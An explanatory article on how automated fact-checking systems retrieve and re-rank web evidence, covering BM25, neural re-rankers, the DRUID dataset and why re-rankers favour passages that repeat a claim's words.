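# Ranking Noisy Web Evidence for Automated Fact-Checking

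## How fact-checking systems find and rank evidence

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a statement is true by comparing it with evidence gathered from the open web or a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. The process is modelled on newsroom practice. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual steps: a fact-checker picks out a statement, turns it into questions, gathers evidence from relevant sources and reaches a verdict. The paper also cites interviews with professionals from 24 organisations, most of whom did not expect software to take over the final step in the foreseeable future, but wanted help finding evidence. Developers have since tried to automate the whole sequence with large language models, the kind of text-generating model behind ChatGPT. In the pipeline of *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise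 Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), a single model splits a complex claim into parts, finds evidence and writes a verdict with a justification.

A fact-checking system's accuracy depends heavily on the evidence it receives. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) gave two language models evidence marked by human annotators instead of documents returned by a search. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Better ranking alone would not recover all of that gain, because the search misses some of the right documents before ranking begins. On one of the four datasets, which pairs social-media claims with 394,269 scientific abstracts, the best simple keyword search put only about a fifth of the right abstracts in its first twenty results.

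### From a claim to a verdict

The simplest systems use the claim itself as the search query. To check the claim "Norvale banned diesel buses in 2021" (Norvale is a fictional town), such a system sends that sentence to a search engine such as Google or Bing and downloads the top results. This step is called first-stage retrieval. It is a fast, coarse search meant to miss as little as possible, so it also returns many useless results. If the evidence is in a fixed collection, the system searches that collection instead. It can match words or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Many systems do both and merge the two lists of results.

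Web pages are long, so the system splits them into passages. *Contrastive Learning to Improve Retrieval for Real-world Fact Checking* (Sriram, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses passages of 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A new passage starts every 100 tokens, so neighbouring passages overlap, and each begins with the page title. This produced about 500 passages per question. For Norvale, they might include a paragraph of council minutes, a forum thread, a timetable, a cookie notice and many passages about buses in other towns.

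A re-ranker, a slower model that estimates how well each passage fits the claim, then orders the candidates, and the system keeps only the highest-ranked ones. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, let each search return at most 40 candidates and passed on no more than eight passages of up to 2,400 characters each, so a passage ranked ninth could not affect the verdict. Finally, a language model receives the claim with the remaining passages and returns a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. Some datasets add a label for conflicting evidence.

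### BM25: ranking by shared words

BM25, a formula from the 1990s, needs no neural network and no training. It scores a passage by the query words the passage contains. Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, a widely usable software version, computes it like this:

$$\text{score}(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,D)}{f(t,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

$$\text{IDF}(t)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)$$

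Here *f(t,D)* is the number of times the word *t* occurs in passage *D*, |*D*| is the length of the passage, *L* is the average passage length, *N* is the number of passages in the collection, and *n<sub>t</sub>* is the number that contain the word. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. The fraction grows with each repetition of a word but never reaches 1, which limits how much repetition can raise a passage's score. The constant *k*<sub>1</sub> sets how fast that growth levels off, and *b* sets how strongly long passages are penalized. Common values are *k*<sub>1</sub> = 1.5 and *b* = 0.75. Some versions multiply the fraction by *k*<sub>1</sub> + 1, which changes every score by the same factor and so does not affect the ranking.

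Suppose the collection holds 1,000 passages averaging 100 words. One candidate is a 60-word forum post that begins "Has anyone else heard that Norvale banned diesel buses in 2021? My neighbour in Norvale swears by it." The other is a 100-word extract from the council minutes that includes the sentence "From 1 March 2021 only electric buses may run on public routes in Norvale." The system ignores the word "in" and adds up the scores for the remaining words.

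| Word in the claim | Passages containing it | IDF | Forum post: count, points | Council minutes: count, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norvale | 8 | 4.77 | 2, 3.13 | 1, 1.91 |
| banned | 50 | 2.99 | 1, 1.46 | 0, 0 |
| diesel | 39 | 3.23 | 1, 1.58 | 0, 0 |
| buses | 100 | 2.30 | 1, 1.12 | 1, 0.92 |
| 2021 | 200 | 1.61 | 1, 0.78 | 1, 0.64 |
| Total | | | 8.07 | 3.47 |

The rumour scores far higher than the minutes. A reader can infer that a rule allowing only electric buses excludes diesel ones, but the formula does not account for that inference. People build neural re-rankers to try to capture it.

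### Three kinds of re-ranker

A cross-encoder processes claim and passage together. Nogueira and Cho built one from Google's language model BERT in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (2019). *Learning Representations and Agents for Information Retrieval* (2019) describes the steps. The query and one passage go into the network as a single text of at most 512 tokens, and the network relates every word to every other. A small final layer turns the result into a probability that the passage is relevant. The system repeats this for each passage and sorts the passages by probability. Nogueira and Cho trained on MS MARCO, a collection of about a million real search queries with passages that people had marked as relevant. A model trained this way learns which passages answer search queries, which is not quite the same as learning which passages prove or disprove a claim.

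A cross-encoder needs one full pass through the network for every pair of claim and passage, and none of this can be done in advance. In *Neural Re-rankers for Evidence Retrieval in the FEVEROUS Task*, Saeed, Alfarano and colleagues timed a cross-encoder on claims checked against Wikipedia. Re-ranking 200 candidate pages per claim took 140 minutes over their development set and re-ranking 500 took 345 minutes, but the final score barely changed (0.216 against 0.219).

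Late interaction moves most of that work ahead of time. In Khattab and Zaharia's *ColBERT* (2020), the network encodes claim and passage separately and keeps one vector, a short list of numbers, for each token. The score is

$$S(q,d)=\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;E_{q_i}\cdot E_{d_j}$$

For each token *i* of the claim, the system finds the most similar token *j* in the passage, then adds up the similarity scores of these best matches. Each token's vector depends on the surrounding words, so "banned" in the claim could match "only" in the minutes, although the two words share almost no letters. Since a passage's vectors do not depend on the claim, the system can compute them once and store them. Khattab and Zaharia encoded nine million passages in about three hours on four graphics processors. Their method re-ranked passages more than 170 times faster than comparable BERT cross-encoders and ranked them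 about as well. On the live web, this saves less time because the system has to encode newly downloaded pages while checking the claim.

The remaining kind is a general-purpose language model prompted to sort passages. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, proposed a prompt for this, known as RankGPT. It first tells the model that it is an assistant that ranks passages by their relevance to a query. It then gives the numbered passages one at a time and asks for only the numbers, listed from most to least relevant. For three candidates the output might be "2 > 3 > 1", with no scores. When the candidates do not fit into one prompt, the system sorts them in overlapping batches from the bottom of the list upwards, so that a good passage can rise from batch to batch.

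*Understanding before verifying* (2026) uses a language model to select evidence sentences because the model can compare all the candidates in one prompt, which a cross-encoder cannot do. The model may shorten or reword the sentences it selects, so the system matches each one back to a sentence in the source.

In *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025) timed BM25 and six re-rankers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with Wikipedia passages. Their version has 3,759 questions with an average of 16 passages each.

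| Re-ranker | How it works | Minutes | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | shared words | 0.5 | MacBook Pro laptop |
| Jina turbo | scores each pair, small model | 3 | Nvidia V100 |
| Cohere | commercial scoring service | 15 | Cohere's servers |
| BGE | scores each pair, large model | 42 | Nvidia A100 |
| Jina base | scores each pair, mid-sized model | 80 | Nvidia T4 |
| GPT-4o | orders a numbered list | 135 | Microsoft Azure's servers |
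| GPT-4o mini | orders a numbered list | 145 | OpenAI's servers |

The models ran on machines too different to give exact speed ratios. BGE finished sooner than the smaller Jina base, but on a far stronger processor, and GPT-4o mini, accessed through another company's servers, was slower than the larger GPT-4o. The broad gap is still clear, since BM25 took about 8 milliseconds per question and GPT-4o mini took more than two seconds, with only 16 passages to rank. The comparison includes no late-interaction model.

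The extra time can improve results. *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a contest entry for finding the scientific paper behind a social-media claim. Entries were scored out of 100, with higher scores when the right paper ranked nearer the top. Compared with the first-stage list, a cross-encoder raised the score by 0.93 points on the development data but lowered it by 1.55 on the test data. Re-ranking with a language model contributed most of a 13.67-point gain over BM25. The language model had 50 candidates to choose from and the cross-encoder had 30, so the longer list may explain part of the difference.

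### Measuring a ranking

To grade a ranking, researchers need gold passages, the ones that annotators marked as right to find. Three measures recur.

- Precision at 1, or P@1, is the share of claims for which the top passage is gold. If a re-ranker puts a gold passage first for seven claims out of ten, P@1 is 0.7.
- Recall at *k* is the share of a claim's gold passages that appear among the first *k*. If four passages settle the Norvale claim and three of them make the top ten, recall at 10 is 0.75.
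- nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also rewards height on the list. A gold passage at rank *r* earns 1/log<sub>2</sub>(*r* + 1), and the total over the first ten ranks is divided by the total for a perfect order. A lone gold passage in third place earns 1/log<sub>2</sub>4, so nDCG@10 is 0.5.

The choice of measure depends on how the system will use the evidence. Hagström and colleagues mainly use P@1, because one of their datasets has only two to five passages per claim. Usmanova and colleagues prefer recall, arguing that many claims cannot be verified without several documents. All three measures are only as reliable as the gold labels. For example, in *From Articles to Premises* (2026), the gold sentences for a claim are the ones in its own published fact-check, so an equally good sentence from another article counts as a miss.

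### Relevance, sufficiency and reliability

A re-ranker gives each passage a single score or rank, which has to reflect whether the passage is about the claim, whether it is sufficient evidence to settle the claim, and whether its source is credible. The forum post on Norvale is about the claim but doesn't settle it. The council minutes do settle it, and the council is in a position to know. A page from a diesel engine dealer might say, "Norvale never banned diesel buses. The council dropped the plan in 2021." If true, this refutes the claim, and it repeats nearly all of the claim's words. The BM25 formula doesn't account for who wrote a page, and a cross-encoder receives only the text its developers give it.

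Sriram and colleagues discuss a claim that Donald Trump's COVID-19 treatment, made by Regeneron, was developed from fetal tissue. A standard retrieval model's top result was a paragraph on the drug's clinical trials, which was on topic but didn't help check the claim. After further training on fact-checking examples, the model's top result was a paragraph on how the company had developed the antibodies from genetically modified mice and from humans.

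Some claims can't be verified from a single passage. Pavlíček and colleagues construct the claim "The founder of Acme was born in France", which takes three passages to verify: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The last passage shares only the country's name with the claim, so a ranker that judges passages one by one is likely to discard it. Hagström and colleagues count a web passage as gold only if it is enough to support or refute the claim. This test is stricter than relevance, and a passage that supplies only one of several necessary facts would fail it.

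### FEVER and the advantage of Wikipedia

Researchers developed many of these methods around FEVER, a dataset that James Thorne, Andreas Vlachos and colleagues released in 2018. Annotators wrote its claims from Wikipedia sentences, and a system has to find the evidence in Wikipedia and choose among the three verdicts. In a typical entry, as Nakov and colleagues describe it, BM25 or a similar method finds articles, a similarity score picks sentences from them, and a classifier compares those sentences with the claim.

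Ranking was easier when both claims and evidence came from Wikipedia. A claim written from a Wikipedia sentence tends to keep its names and some of its wording. Sriram and colleagues describe such claims as largely short and factoid, most with no more than two entities (people, places, organisations), and Wikipedia usually has an article under each name. The text is also clean, and systems don't have to judge whether to trust the source, because the task treats Wikipedia as the standard of truth. Neural re-rankers did well on this evidence. In Saeed and colleagues' test, a cross-encoder raised the share of correct pages among the top five from 69% to about 79%. Hagström and colleagues found that this kind of lead over word matching shrinks on passages from the web.

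Changing only the claims can make the search harder. Lù ran BM25 on FEVER and Climate-FEVER, which both check claims against Wikipedia, though Climate-FEVER uses real-world claims about the climate. Across versions and settings of BM25, nDCG@10 ranged from 47 to 64 out of 100 on FEVER and from 13 to 18 on Climate-FEVER. Part of the drop occurs because each climate claim needs several pieces of evidence, which makes a perfect list harder to produce.

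The size of the collection also matters. Pavlíček and colleagues first gave their system small stores that held only evidence selected through the annotations, and one search retrieved all the evidence needed for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. When they ran the same claims against about twenty million Wikipedia passages or, for real-world claims, an archive of web pages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points.

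## What automatic search returns for a fact-checked claim

A system that checks FEVER's claims has a known source to search for evidence, but a rumour comes with no such source, and a web search for it may return nothing useful. For *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) ran automatic web searches for a set of claims, most of which fact-checkers had already judged, and paid people to label the passages returned. The resulting dataset is called DRUID (Dataset of Retrieved Unreliable, Insufficient and Difficult-to-understand context). The 2025 comparison of re-rankers, also led by Lovisa Hagström, uses DRUID as its web test.

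### The claims

The team collected only English claims, using a Google service that indexes published fact-checks. Six of the seven sources are fact-checking organisations. The seventh, Borderlines, is an existing dataset about territorial disputes, with claims such as "Sapodilla Cay is a territory of Guatemala". According to the *Dataset Card for DRUID*, the Borderlines claims have no claimant or fact-check verdict.

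| Source | Subject | Claims | Claim-passage pairs | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check Your Fact | US rumours and politics | 220 | 890 | 0.77 |
| Science Feedback | science, climate, health | 220 | 913 | 0.64 |
| FactCheckNI | Northern Ireland | 109 | 429 | 0.50 |
| Factly | India | 180 | 739 | 0.80 |
| PolitiFact | US politics | 220 | 931 | 0.74 |
| Fact Crescendo | Sri Lanka | 156 | 598 | 0.75 |
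| Borderlines | territorial disputes | 224 | 990 | 0.53 |
| Total | | 1,329 | 5,490 | 0.71 |

Fact-checkers publish mostly on false claims, and often on American ones, so a random sample would have been unbalanced. The team tried to spread the claims evenly over the sources first, then over true, false and half-true verdicts, and then over the periods before and after 2023. Later claims were less likely to be in the training data of the language models they wanted to test. There were too few claims of some kinds, so the balance is only approximate.

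Each organisation has its own verdict scale, so the team reduced them all to three labels. "Misleading" and "Flawed reasoning" became false, and "Partly true" became half-true. The team dropped claims with verdicts that were not on its conversion list. The list omits "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact's label for the most blatant falsehoods, so DRUID probably lacks claims with that verdict. The team also removed every claim that mentioned a photo or video.

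### From forty search results to four passages

For each claim, the team went through these steps:

1. They sent the claim to Google and Bing as a query, kept the top 20 results from each and removed duplicates. They did this in October 2024, and from here on they ignored the order in which the search engines had listed the pages.
2. They cut each page at its paragraph breaks. Paragraphs under 200 words stayed whole, and longer ones became several pieces of up to 200 words.
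3. They deleted sentences that nearly repeated the claim.
4. They scored every remaining piece against the claim with a commercial re-ranker from the company Cohere.
5. They chose the four pages whose best piece scored highest, with the condition that at least two had to be older than the fact-check.
6. From each chosen page they joined the three best pieces into one passage, or fewer if three would have exceeded 300 words.
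7. They added the fact-check's own summary, written by the author of the article, as a fifth passage where they had one.

A DRUID passage can therefore combine paragraphs from different parts of a page, separated by "[...]". The team chose the word limits by trial and error, inspecting what different settings produced.

Nobody can now repeat the collection in the same way, because Microsoft retired the public Bing search interface on 11 August 2025. Google's Custom Search JSON API, which supplied the other half of the results, no longer accepts new customers and will close on 1 January 2027.

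### Why the team deleted sentences that repeat the claim

Without step 3, the Cohere model tended to pick text that mostly repeated the claim. Such text matches the query almost perfectly but gives no reason to believe the claim. Hagström and colleagues later measured a similar weakness in a range of re-rankers.

The filter uses ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that researchers developed for grading automatic summaries. It looks for the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its usual form the score is

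$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

where *L* is the length of that shared sequence and *m* and *n* are the lengths of the two texts in words. The team deleted any sentence that scored above 0.8 against the claim.

The claim "Norvale banned diesel buses in 2021" has six words. The sentence "Norvale banned diesel buses in early 2021" has seven and contains all six in order, so it scores 12/13, or 0.92, and the filter removes it. "Has anyone else heard that Norvale banned diesel buses in 2021?" also contains all six, but its eleven words lower the score to 0.71, so the filter keeps it even though it only repeats the rumour. The filter can also remove good evidence, since "Norvale never banned diesel buses in 2021" scores 0.92 as well.

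Claims of more than one sentence cause a different problem, because the filter compares one sentence at a time with the whole claim. One DRUID claim about unemployment insurance in Wisconsin begins "Before the pandemic, just over 40,000 were on continuing UI claims" and gives the current figure in a second sentence. A sentence that copies only the first half of this claim can score no more than about 0.65. One passage that Hagström and colleagues show for the claim is a list of politicians' statements that repeats the first half twice.

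In the finished dataset, 4.6% of the passages still contain the claim word for word. Some of these passages may be fact-check summaries, because the team describes the filter only for pages found by search.

### Dates and fact-checking pages

The team included the two older pages in step 5 to imitate a fact-checker who starts work before anyone else has published a verdict. The *Dataset Card for DRUID* explains that "older" means older than the day the fact-checking site posted the claim, which may have been circulating for some time by then. A news report that appeared between the rumour and the fact-check therefore counts as older evidence, although the person who first made the claim could not have read it beforehand.

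*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) describes a search that discards results from more than 150 fact-checking domains and requests only pages published before the claim. DRUID, by contrast, keeps later pages and other people's fact-checks, and labels the passages that come from them so that researchers can measure their effect. About half of its claim-evidence pairs contain a passage published after the claim.

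### What the annotators had to decide

The team recruited annotators through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and had two of them label each passage. Annotators had to be fluent in English, hold at least an undergraduate degree and be British, American or Irish. They were paid about £9 an hour. The team showed them the claim, who made it, the passage, and the dates of the claim and the passage, and told them to ignore anything else they knew.

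Annotators first decided whether a passage was relevant. A passage about the same people, places or subject as the claim counted as relevant even if it neither confirmed nor denied the claim. They then gave each relevant passage one of six stance labels. The instructions explain most of the labels with the claim "Hate speech is not protected by the first amendment", which concerns the free-speech clause of the US constitution.

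| Label | Rule, or example from the instructions | Pairs in DRUID |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | enough to confirm every part of the claim | 909 |
| Refutes | the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld offensive speech | 1,760 |
| Insufficient, leaning towards support | hate speech is unprotected in most situations | 685 |
| Insufficient, leaning towards refutation | hate speech is protected in some situations | 557 |
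| Insufficient, contradictory | one speaker calls it protected, another denies it | 410 |
| Insufficient, neutral | free speech has some exceptions | 1,078 |
| Not relevant | rising temperatures threaten bees | 91 |

Most fact-checking datasets have a single label for evidence that does not settle the claim. The team found that splitting this label into four improved agreement between annotators, perhaps because they no longer had to give the same label to a passage that partly confirms a claim and one that only mentions its subject.

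Three other rules affect which passages DRUID counts as sufficient. A passage that quotes the claim only to introduce it doesn't support it. For a claim with several parts, a passage must confirm all of them to count as support, but it refutes the claim if it disproves just one. The sentence "This claim is false" counts as refuting on its own, so a passage can be gold in DRUID without containing any facts that a reader could check.

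Agreement across the whole dataset was 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It ranged from 0.80 for the Indian site Factly down to 0.50 for FactCheckNI. The British, Irish and American annotators agreed least on Northern Ireland and agreed well on India and Sri Lanka, so unfamiliarity with local affairs can't be the main reason for the low scores. Agreement was also low for Borderlines, at 0.53. This matters to anyone who uses parts of DRUID separately, as *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) does with the Borderlines, PolitiFact and Science Feedback claims.

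### On topic, but only half of it sufficient

Only 91 of the 5,490 pairs, fewer than 2%, contain an irrelevant passage, so the search engines and the re-ranker were good at finding text on the right subject. But in 2,730 pairs, about half, the passage is relevant and does not settle the claim. In the remaining 2,669 it does, and refutations outnumber confirmations by nearly two to one. False claims are easier to find on fact-checking sites, and the rule about claims with several parts also makes it easier for a passage to be labeled a refutation than a confirmation.

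Hagström and colleagues attribute the insufficient half to automatic retrieval, and note that even commercial search engines combined with a strong re-ranker can't reliably find good evidence. They didn't train the re-ranker for the task. Doing so might have helped, though they think it would not have solved the whole problem. It's hard to say how much of the problem comes from the re-ranker, because the annotators saw only the passages it ranked highest. For any given claim, the missing evidence might have been in a lower-ranked passage, on a page that neither search engine returned, or nowhere on the web.

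Sufficient passages are also spread unevenly across claims. For their 2025 re-ranker test, Hagström and colleagues needed claims with at least one passage that settles the claim and at least one that does not, and 875 of the 1,329 claims qualified. For most of the others, the search had returned either only sufficient passages or no sufficient ones.

Researchers who use DRUID for other purposes sometimes leave out the insufficient evidence. *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods* (2026), which tests ways to make language models pay more attention to supplied text, excludes it because a method could otherwise fail due to a poor passage. This is sensible for such a test, but it removes a large part of what an automatic fact-checker has to work with.

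### One claim and its four passages

One claim in DRUID is "WikiLeaks has published the 1st list of black money holders in Swiss banks." WikiLeaks publishes leaked documents, and "black money" is an Indian term for wealth hidden from the tax authorities. Hagström and colleagues print the four passages DRUID has for this claim. The last column of this table shows how many of the claim's 13 words appear in each passage.

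| Source | Content of the passage | Label | Claim words found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factly | a denial that WikiLeaks ever published such a list, and the verdict "FALSE" | refutes | 10 |
| DigitEye, another Indian fact-checking site | an account of a viral post with 24 names, then a report that WikiLeaks' website has no such list and that WikiLeaks disowned a similar one in 2011 | refutes | 11 |
| wikileaks.org | a copy of a 2011 news item about a second list of Indian account holders, which Germany was going to share | insufficient | 8 |
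| a Google Groups message | a single fragment that mentions an attached file, "List of Black Money Holders from Wiki" | insufficient | 5 |

All four passages are on the subject. The third comes from WikiLeaks' own website, but the list it describes came from the Germans and is irrelevant to whether WikiLeaks published one. The fourth is a fragment of an email, without its attachment. Someone who believed the rumour could easily mistake either of these last two for confirmation.

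Both useful passages are fact-checks, partly because of the nature of the claim. WikiLeaks had no reason to keep a list of what it has not published, so a clear denial exists only because somebody checked. A system without access to other people's fact-checks would have only the news item and the email.

Simple word matching would have worked well here because the two fact-checks repeat more of the claim's words than the other two passages do. An article that fact-checks a rumour naturally uses the rumour's words.

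### Turning "difficult to understand" into numbers

DRUID's label "difficult" is less well supported than its label "insufficient". The team first asked people to rate properties of the passages such as difficulty and uncertainty, but the annotators disagreed so much that the team switched to measures a computer can calculate. The team argued that these measures might also explain how a language model uses a passage better than people's impressions of it would.

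The Flesch reading ease score uses only the length of sentences and words:

$$206.835-1.015\cdot\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-84.6\cdot\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher scores mean easier text. The team also recorded the lengths of claim and passage in characters, and the passage's perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

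Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to each of the *N* tokens, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 16 means the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. The team calculated perplexity with two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B.

To identify passages that refer to the claim only indirectly, the team used software to find the names in the claim, then calculated the share that reappear in the passage. Council minutes that refer only to "the city", for example, would not contain the name Norvale. The team detected uncertain language with a dictionary of hedging words and phrases. It also measured the share of the claim's words that the passage contains, and the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of different words the two texts share divided by the number of different words in the two combined. Jaccard similarity falls as passages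 get longer. The short Factly passage on WikiLeaks contains 77% of the claim's words but has a Jaccard similarity of only 0.43.

The team then calculated the same figures for two datasets that researchers often use to study how language models handle supplied text. Both start from simple facts in the Wikidata database. In CounterFact, the claim is a false sentence such as "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by BBC". One passage repeats it exactly, and the other replaces BBC with Google. ConflictQA starts from a language model's answer to a question, for example that George Rankin is a lawyer. One passage supports the answer and describes an invented legal career, and the other is a biography of an Australian soldier and politician of the same name. Some of ConflictQA's passages come from a language model and some from Wikipedia or human annotators. In both datasets, every passage counts as sufficient,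 and exactly half of them support the claim.

| Average, or share of passages | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID | DRUID+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 20,000 | 16,046 | 5,490 | 48,517 |
| Claim length (characters) | 45 | 44 | 89 | 84 |
| Passage length (characters) | 45 | 570 | 745 | 776 |
| Reading ease | 61.7 | 56.3 | 53.5 | 53.2 |
| Perplexity (Llama) | 172.9 | 7.6 | 16.1 | 17.2 |
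| Claim's words found in passage | 93% | 76% | 66% | 58% |
| Claim's names found in passage | 75% | 69% | 56% | 46% |
| Passage repeats claim exactly | 50% | 5.6% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Passage contains a hedging word | 0.1% | 15.3% | 36.5% | 36.6% |

CounterFact's passages are unlike search results. Each is one short sentence, and half are copies of the claim. They are the easiest to read but by far the hardest for the models to predict, because false statements without context are improbable. Perplexity and reading ease evidently measure different kinds of difficulty.

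ConflictQA is much closer to DRUID. Their reading ease scores differ by less than three points, and the standard deviation within DRUID is almost 17, so DRUID's passages are hardly more difficult by that measure. The two differ more clearly in length, hedging and how directly the passages refer to the claim. Length accounts for some of the hedging, since a longer passage has more room for a word like "perhaps". But if hedging words were spread evenly through the text, the share of ConflictQA passages with one would rise only from 15% to about 20% at DRUID's length, well short of DRUID's 37%.

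### What keeping only the top-ranked text changes

The last column of the table describes DRUID+, a larger, unlabelled version. It covers 2,005 claims with up to 40 passages each, one from every page the search returned, regardless of the re-ranker's score. The re-ranker only selected the extracts within each page.

DRUID and DRUID+ have nearly the same reading ease, perplexity, passage length and share of passages with hedging words, so choosing the pages made almost no difference to how hard the text is by these measures. But the passages in DRUID share more words and names with the claim, and they repeat it word for word more than three times as often, even after the filter. Pages from fact-checking sites make up 41% of DRUID and 14% of DRUID+, though part of the difference comes from the summaries the team added by hand, which make up a larger share of five passages than of forty.

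The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the re-ranker, because the two versions contain different mixtures of claims. Borderlines supplies a quarter of the claims in DRUID+ and a sixth of those in DRUID. A bigger limitation is that nobody has labelled the tens of thousands of passages that appear only in DRUID+, so it is unknown how many of them would have settled a claim for which the top-ranked passages were insufficient.

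## Why re-rankers favour passages that repeat the claim

Each passage in DRUID is labelled for whether it settles its claim, so DRUID can be used to grade re-rankers on web evidence. Hagström and colleagues (2025) ran six re-rankers on these passages and counted how often the top-ranked passage was labelled as settling the claim. This happened for 73% of claims with the best re-rankers and 66% with BM25, which only matches words. On real search questions answered from Wikipedia, the best re-ranker scored 85% and BM25 46%.

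They attribute the small gap to distractors, passages that share many words with the claim but don't settle it. A claim that has spread widely online has many distractors, and a re-ranker that gives weight to shared words may rank one above plainly worded evidence. Their data support some parts of this explanation better than others.

### The three datasets

Without any further training, Hagström and colleagues tested the six re-rankers timed earlier, giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the RankGPT prompt. Each re-ranker received a query and that query's own set of passages, so the test does not cover first-stage retrieval.

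| | Natural Questions | LitQA2 | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | a question typed into a search engine | a multiple-choice question about a biology paper | a claim |
| Passages | parts of one Wikipedia page | paragraphs of one scientific article | extracts from different web pages |
| Queries | 3,759 | 124 | 875 |
| Passages per query, average (range) | 16 (4–244) | 145 (33–359) | 4 (2–5) |
| Gold passages per query | 1 | 1 | about 2 |

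The annotators of Natural Questions marked only the first paragraph on the page that answers the question. Later paragraphs may answer it too, so Hagström and colleagues cut each page off after the marked paragraph, which means this gold passage is always last on the list. They don't mention shuffling the list before giving it to GPT-4o, and language models are known to favour some positions over others, so the Natural Questions scores of the two GPT models should be read with a little caution.

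In LitQA2, the query includes the answer options, so it usually contains the words of the right answer, which probably helps BM25. The dataset has 200 questions, but the team could get the articles for only 124.

For DRUID, the query was the bare claim.

### The scores

These P@1 scores are for unmodified passages and queries. Hagström and colleagues also tried adding page titles or background and rewording the query.

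| Re-ranker | Natural Questions | LitQA2 | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Jina turbo | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Jina base | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Cohere | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| BGE | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The best re-ranker beat BM25 by 39 points on Natural Questions, 11 on LitQA2 and 7 on DRUID. The paper reports these gaps as 46%, 15% and 10%, figures that match only if each gap is divided by the re-ranker's score. Dividing by the baseline's score, as is usual, gives about 85%, 16% and 11%.

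A score near 0.7 on 875 claims has a margin of error of about three points either way. Jina turbo, Jina base and Cohere fall within three points of BM25 on DRUID, so only BGE and the two GPT models clearly beat it. On LitQA2, which has 124 questions, the margin is about eight points.

Re-rankers improve on BM25 less on DRUID than on Natural Questions, even after allowing for how well BM25 already does on DRUID. On Natural Questions, BM25 gets 54 questions in 100 wrong, and GPT-4o reduces those errors by nearly three quarters. On DRUID, BM25 gets 34 claims in 100 wrong, and the best re-rankers reduce those errors by only a fifth.

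Hagström and colleagues attribute the GPT models' poor results on LitQA2 to the models' token limits. The passages, 145 on average, were too many for one prompt, so the system sorted them in overlapping batches of 20, moving up two passages at a time. Shared words probably had nothing to do with the low scores.

### Measuring how far the best evidence trails in shared words

To find out where the re-rankers went wrong, Hagström and colleagues devised the separation score. If *G* is the set of gold passages for a query *q*, the score is

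$$D_{\text{BM25}}(q)=\max_{g\in G}\text{BM25}(q,g)-\max_{n\notin G}\text{BM25}(q,n)$$

The separation score is the BM25 score of the best gold passage minus that of the best non-gold passage. Any other measure of text similarity can replace BM25. In the Norvale example, the council minutes scored 3.47 and the forum post 8.07, so the separation score is −4.60.

BM25 puts a gold passage first when the separation score is positive and a distractor first when it is negative. The more negative the score, the bigger the distractor's lead. The scale varies between claims, because long claims and rare words produce larger BM25 scores, so a claim at −4 is not necessarily harder than one at −3.

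**The George Washington quotation (−3.59).** One DRUID claim is that Washington described government as "a dangerous servant and a fearful master". The gold passage is a single sentence: "There is no record of Washington ever making this statement." The distractor comes from a fact-check of the same quotation. It contains the headline, which is a question about whether Washington said it, then the first half of the quotation, and then a paragraph about a similar saying from 1562 about water. The extract leaves out the verdict on whether the quotation is genuine.

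The claim has 22 different words. The distractor contains 21 of them, all except "like", and the gold sentence contains two, "Washington" and "is".

**Unemployment in Wisconsin (−4.71).** The claim, discussed earlier, is that just over 40,000 people were on continuing unemployment claims before the pandemic and well over 100,000 are on benefits now. The gold passage gives official figures of 41,015 claims for a week in March 2020 and 127,745 for a week in late May of a later year. The distractor is the list of politicians' statements, which attributes the first half of the claim to a Twitter post by the politician Mark Born. The list is good evidence that Born made the statement, but it doesn't support the statement itself.

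Here the gold passage contains five of the claim's 20 different words ("the", "were", "on", "there" and "claims"), while the list contains 14. To recognise the gold passage, a re-ranker has to connect "UI" (unemployment insurance) with "unemployment", 41,015 with "just over 40,000" and 127,745 with "well over 100,000". BM25 treats the terms in each pair as unrelated.

Often, though, a passage that repeats the claim's words is also good evidence. A claim that the Police Service of Northern Ireland would use Snapchat to monitor social distancing has a separation score of 3.88. The gold passage describes the story in detail in order to deny it. Fact-checks are usually written like this, which helps to explain why BM25 does better than a random pick on DRUID.

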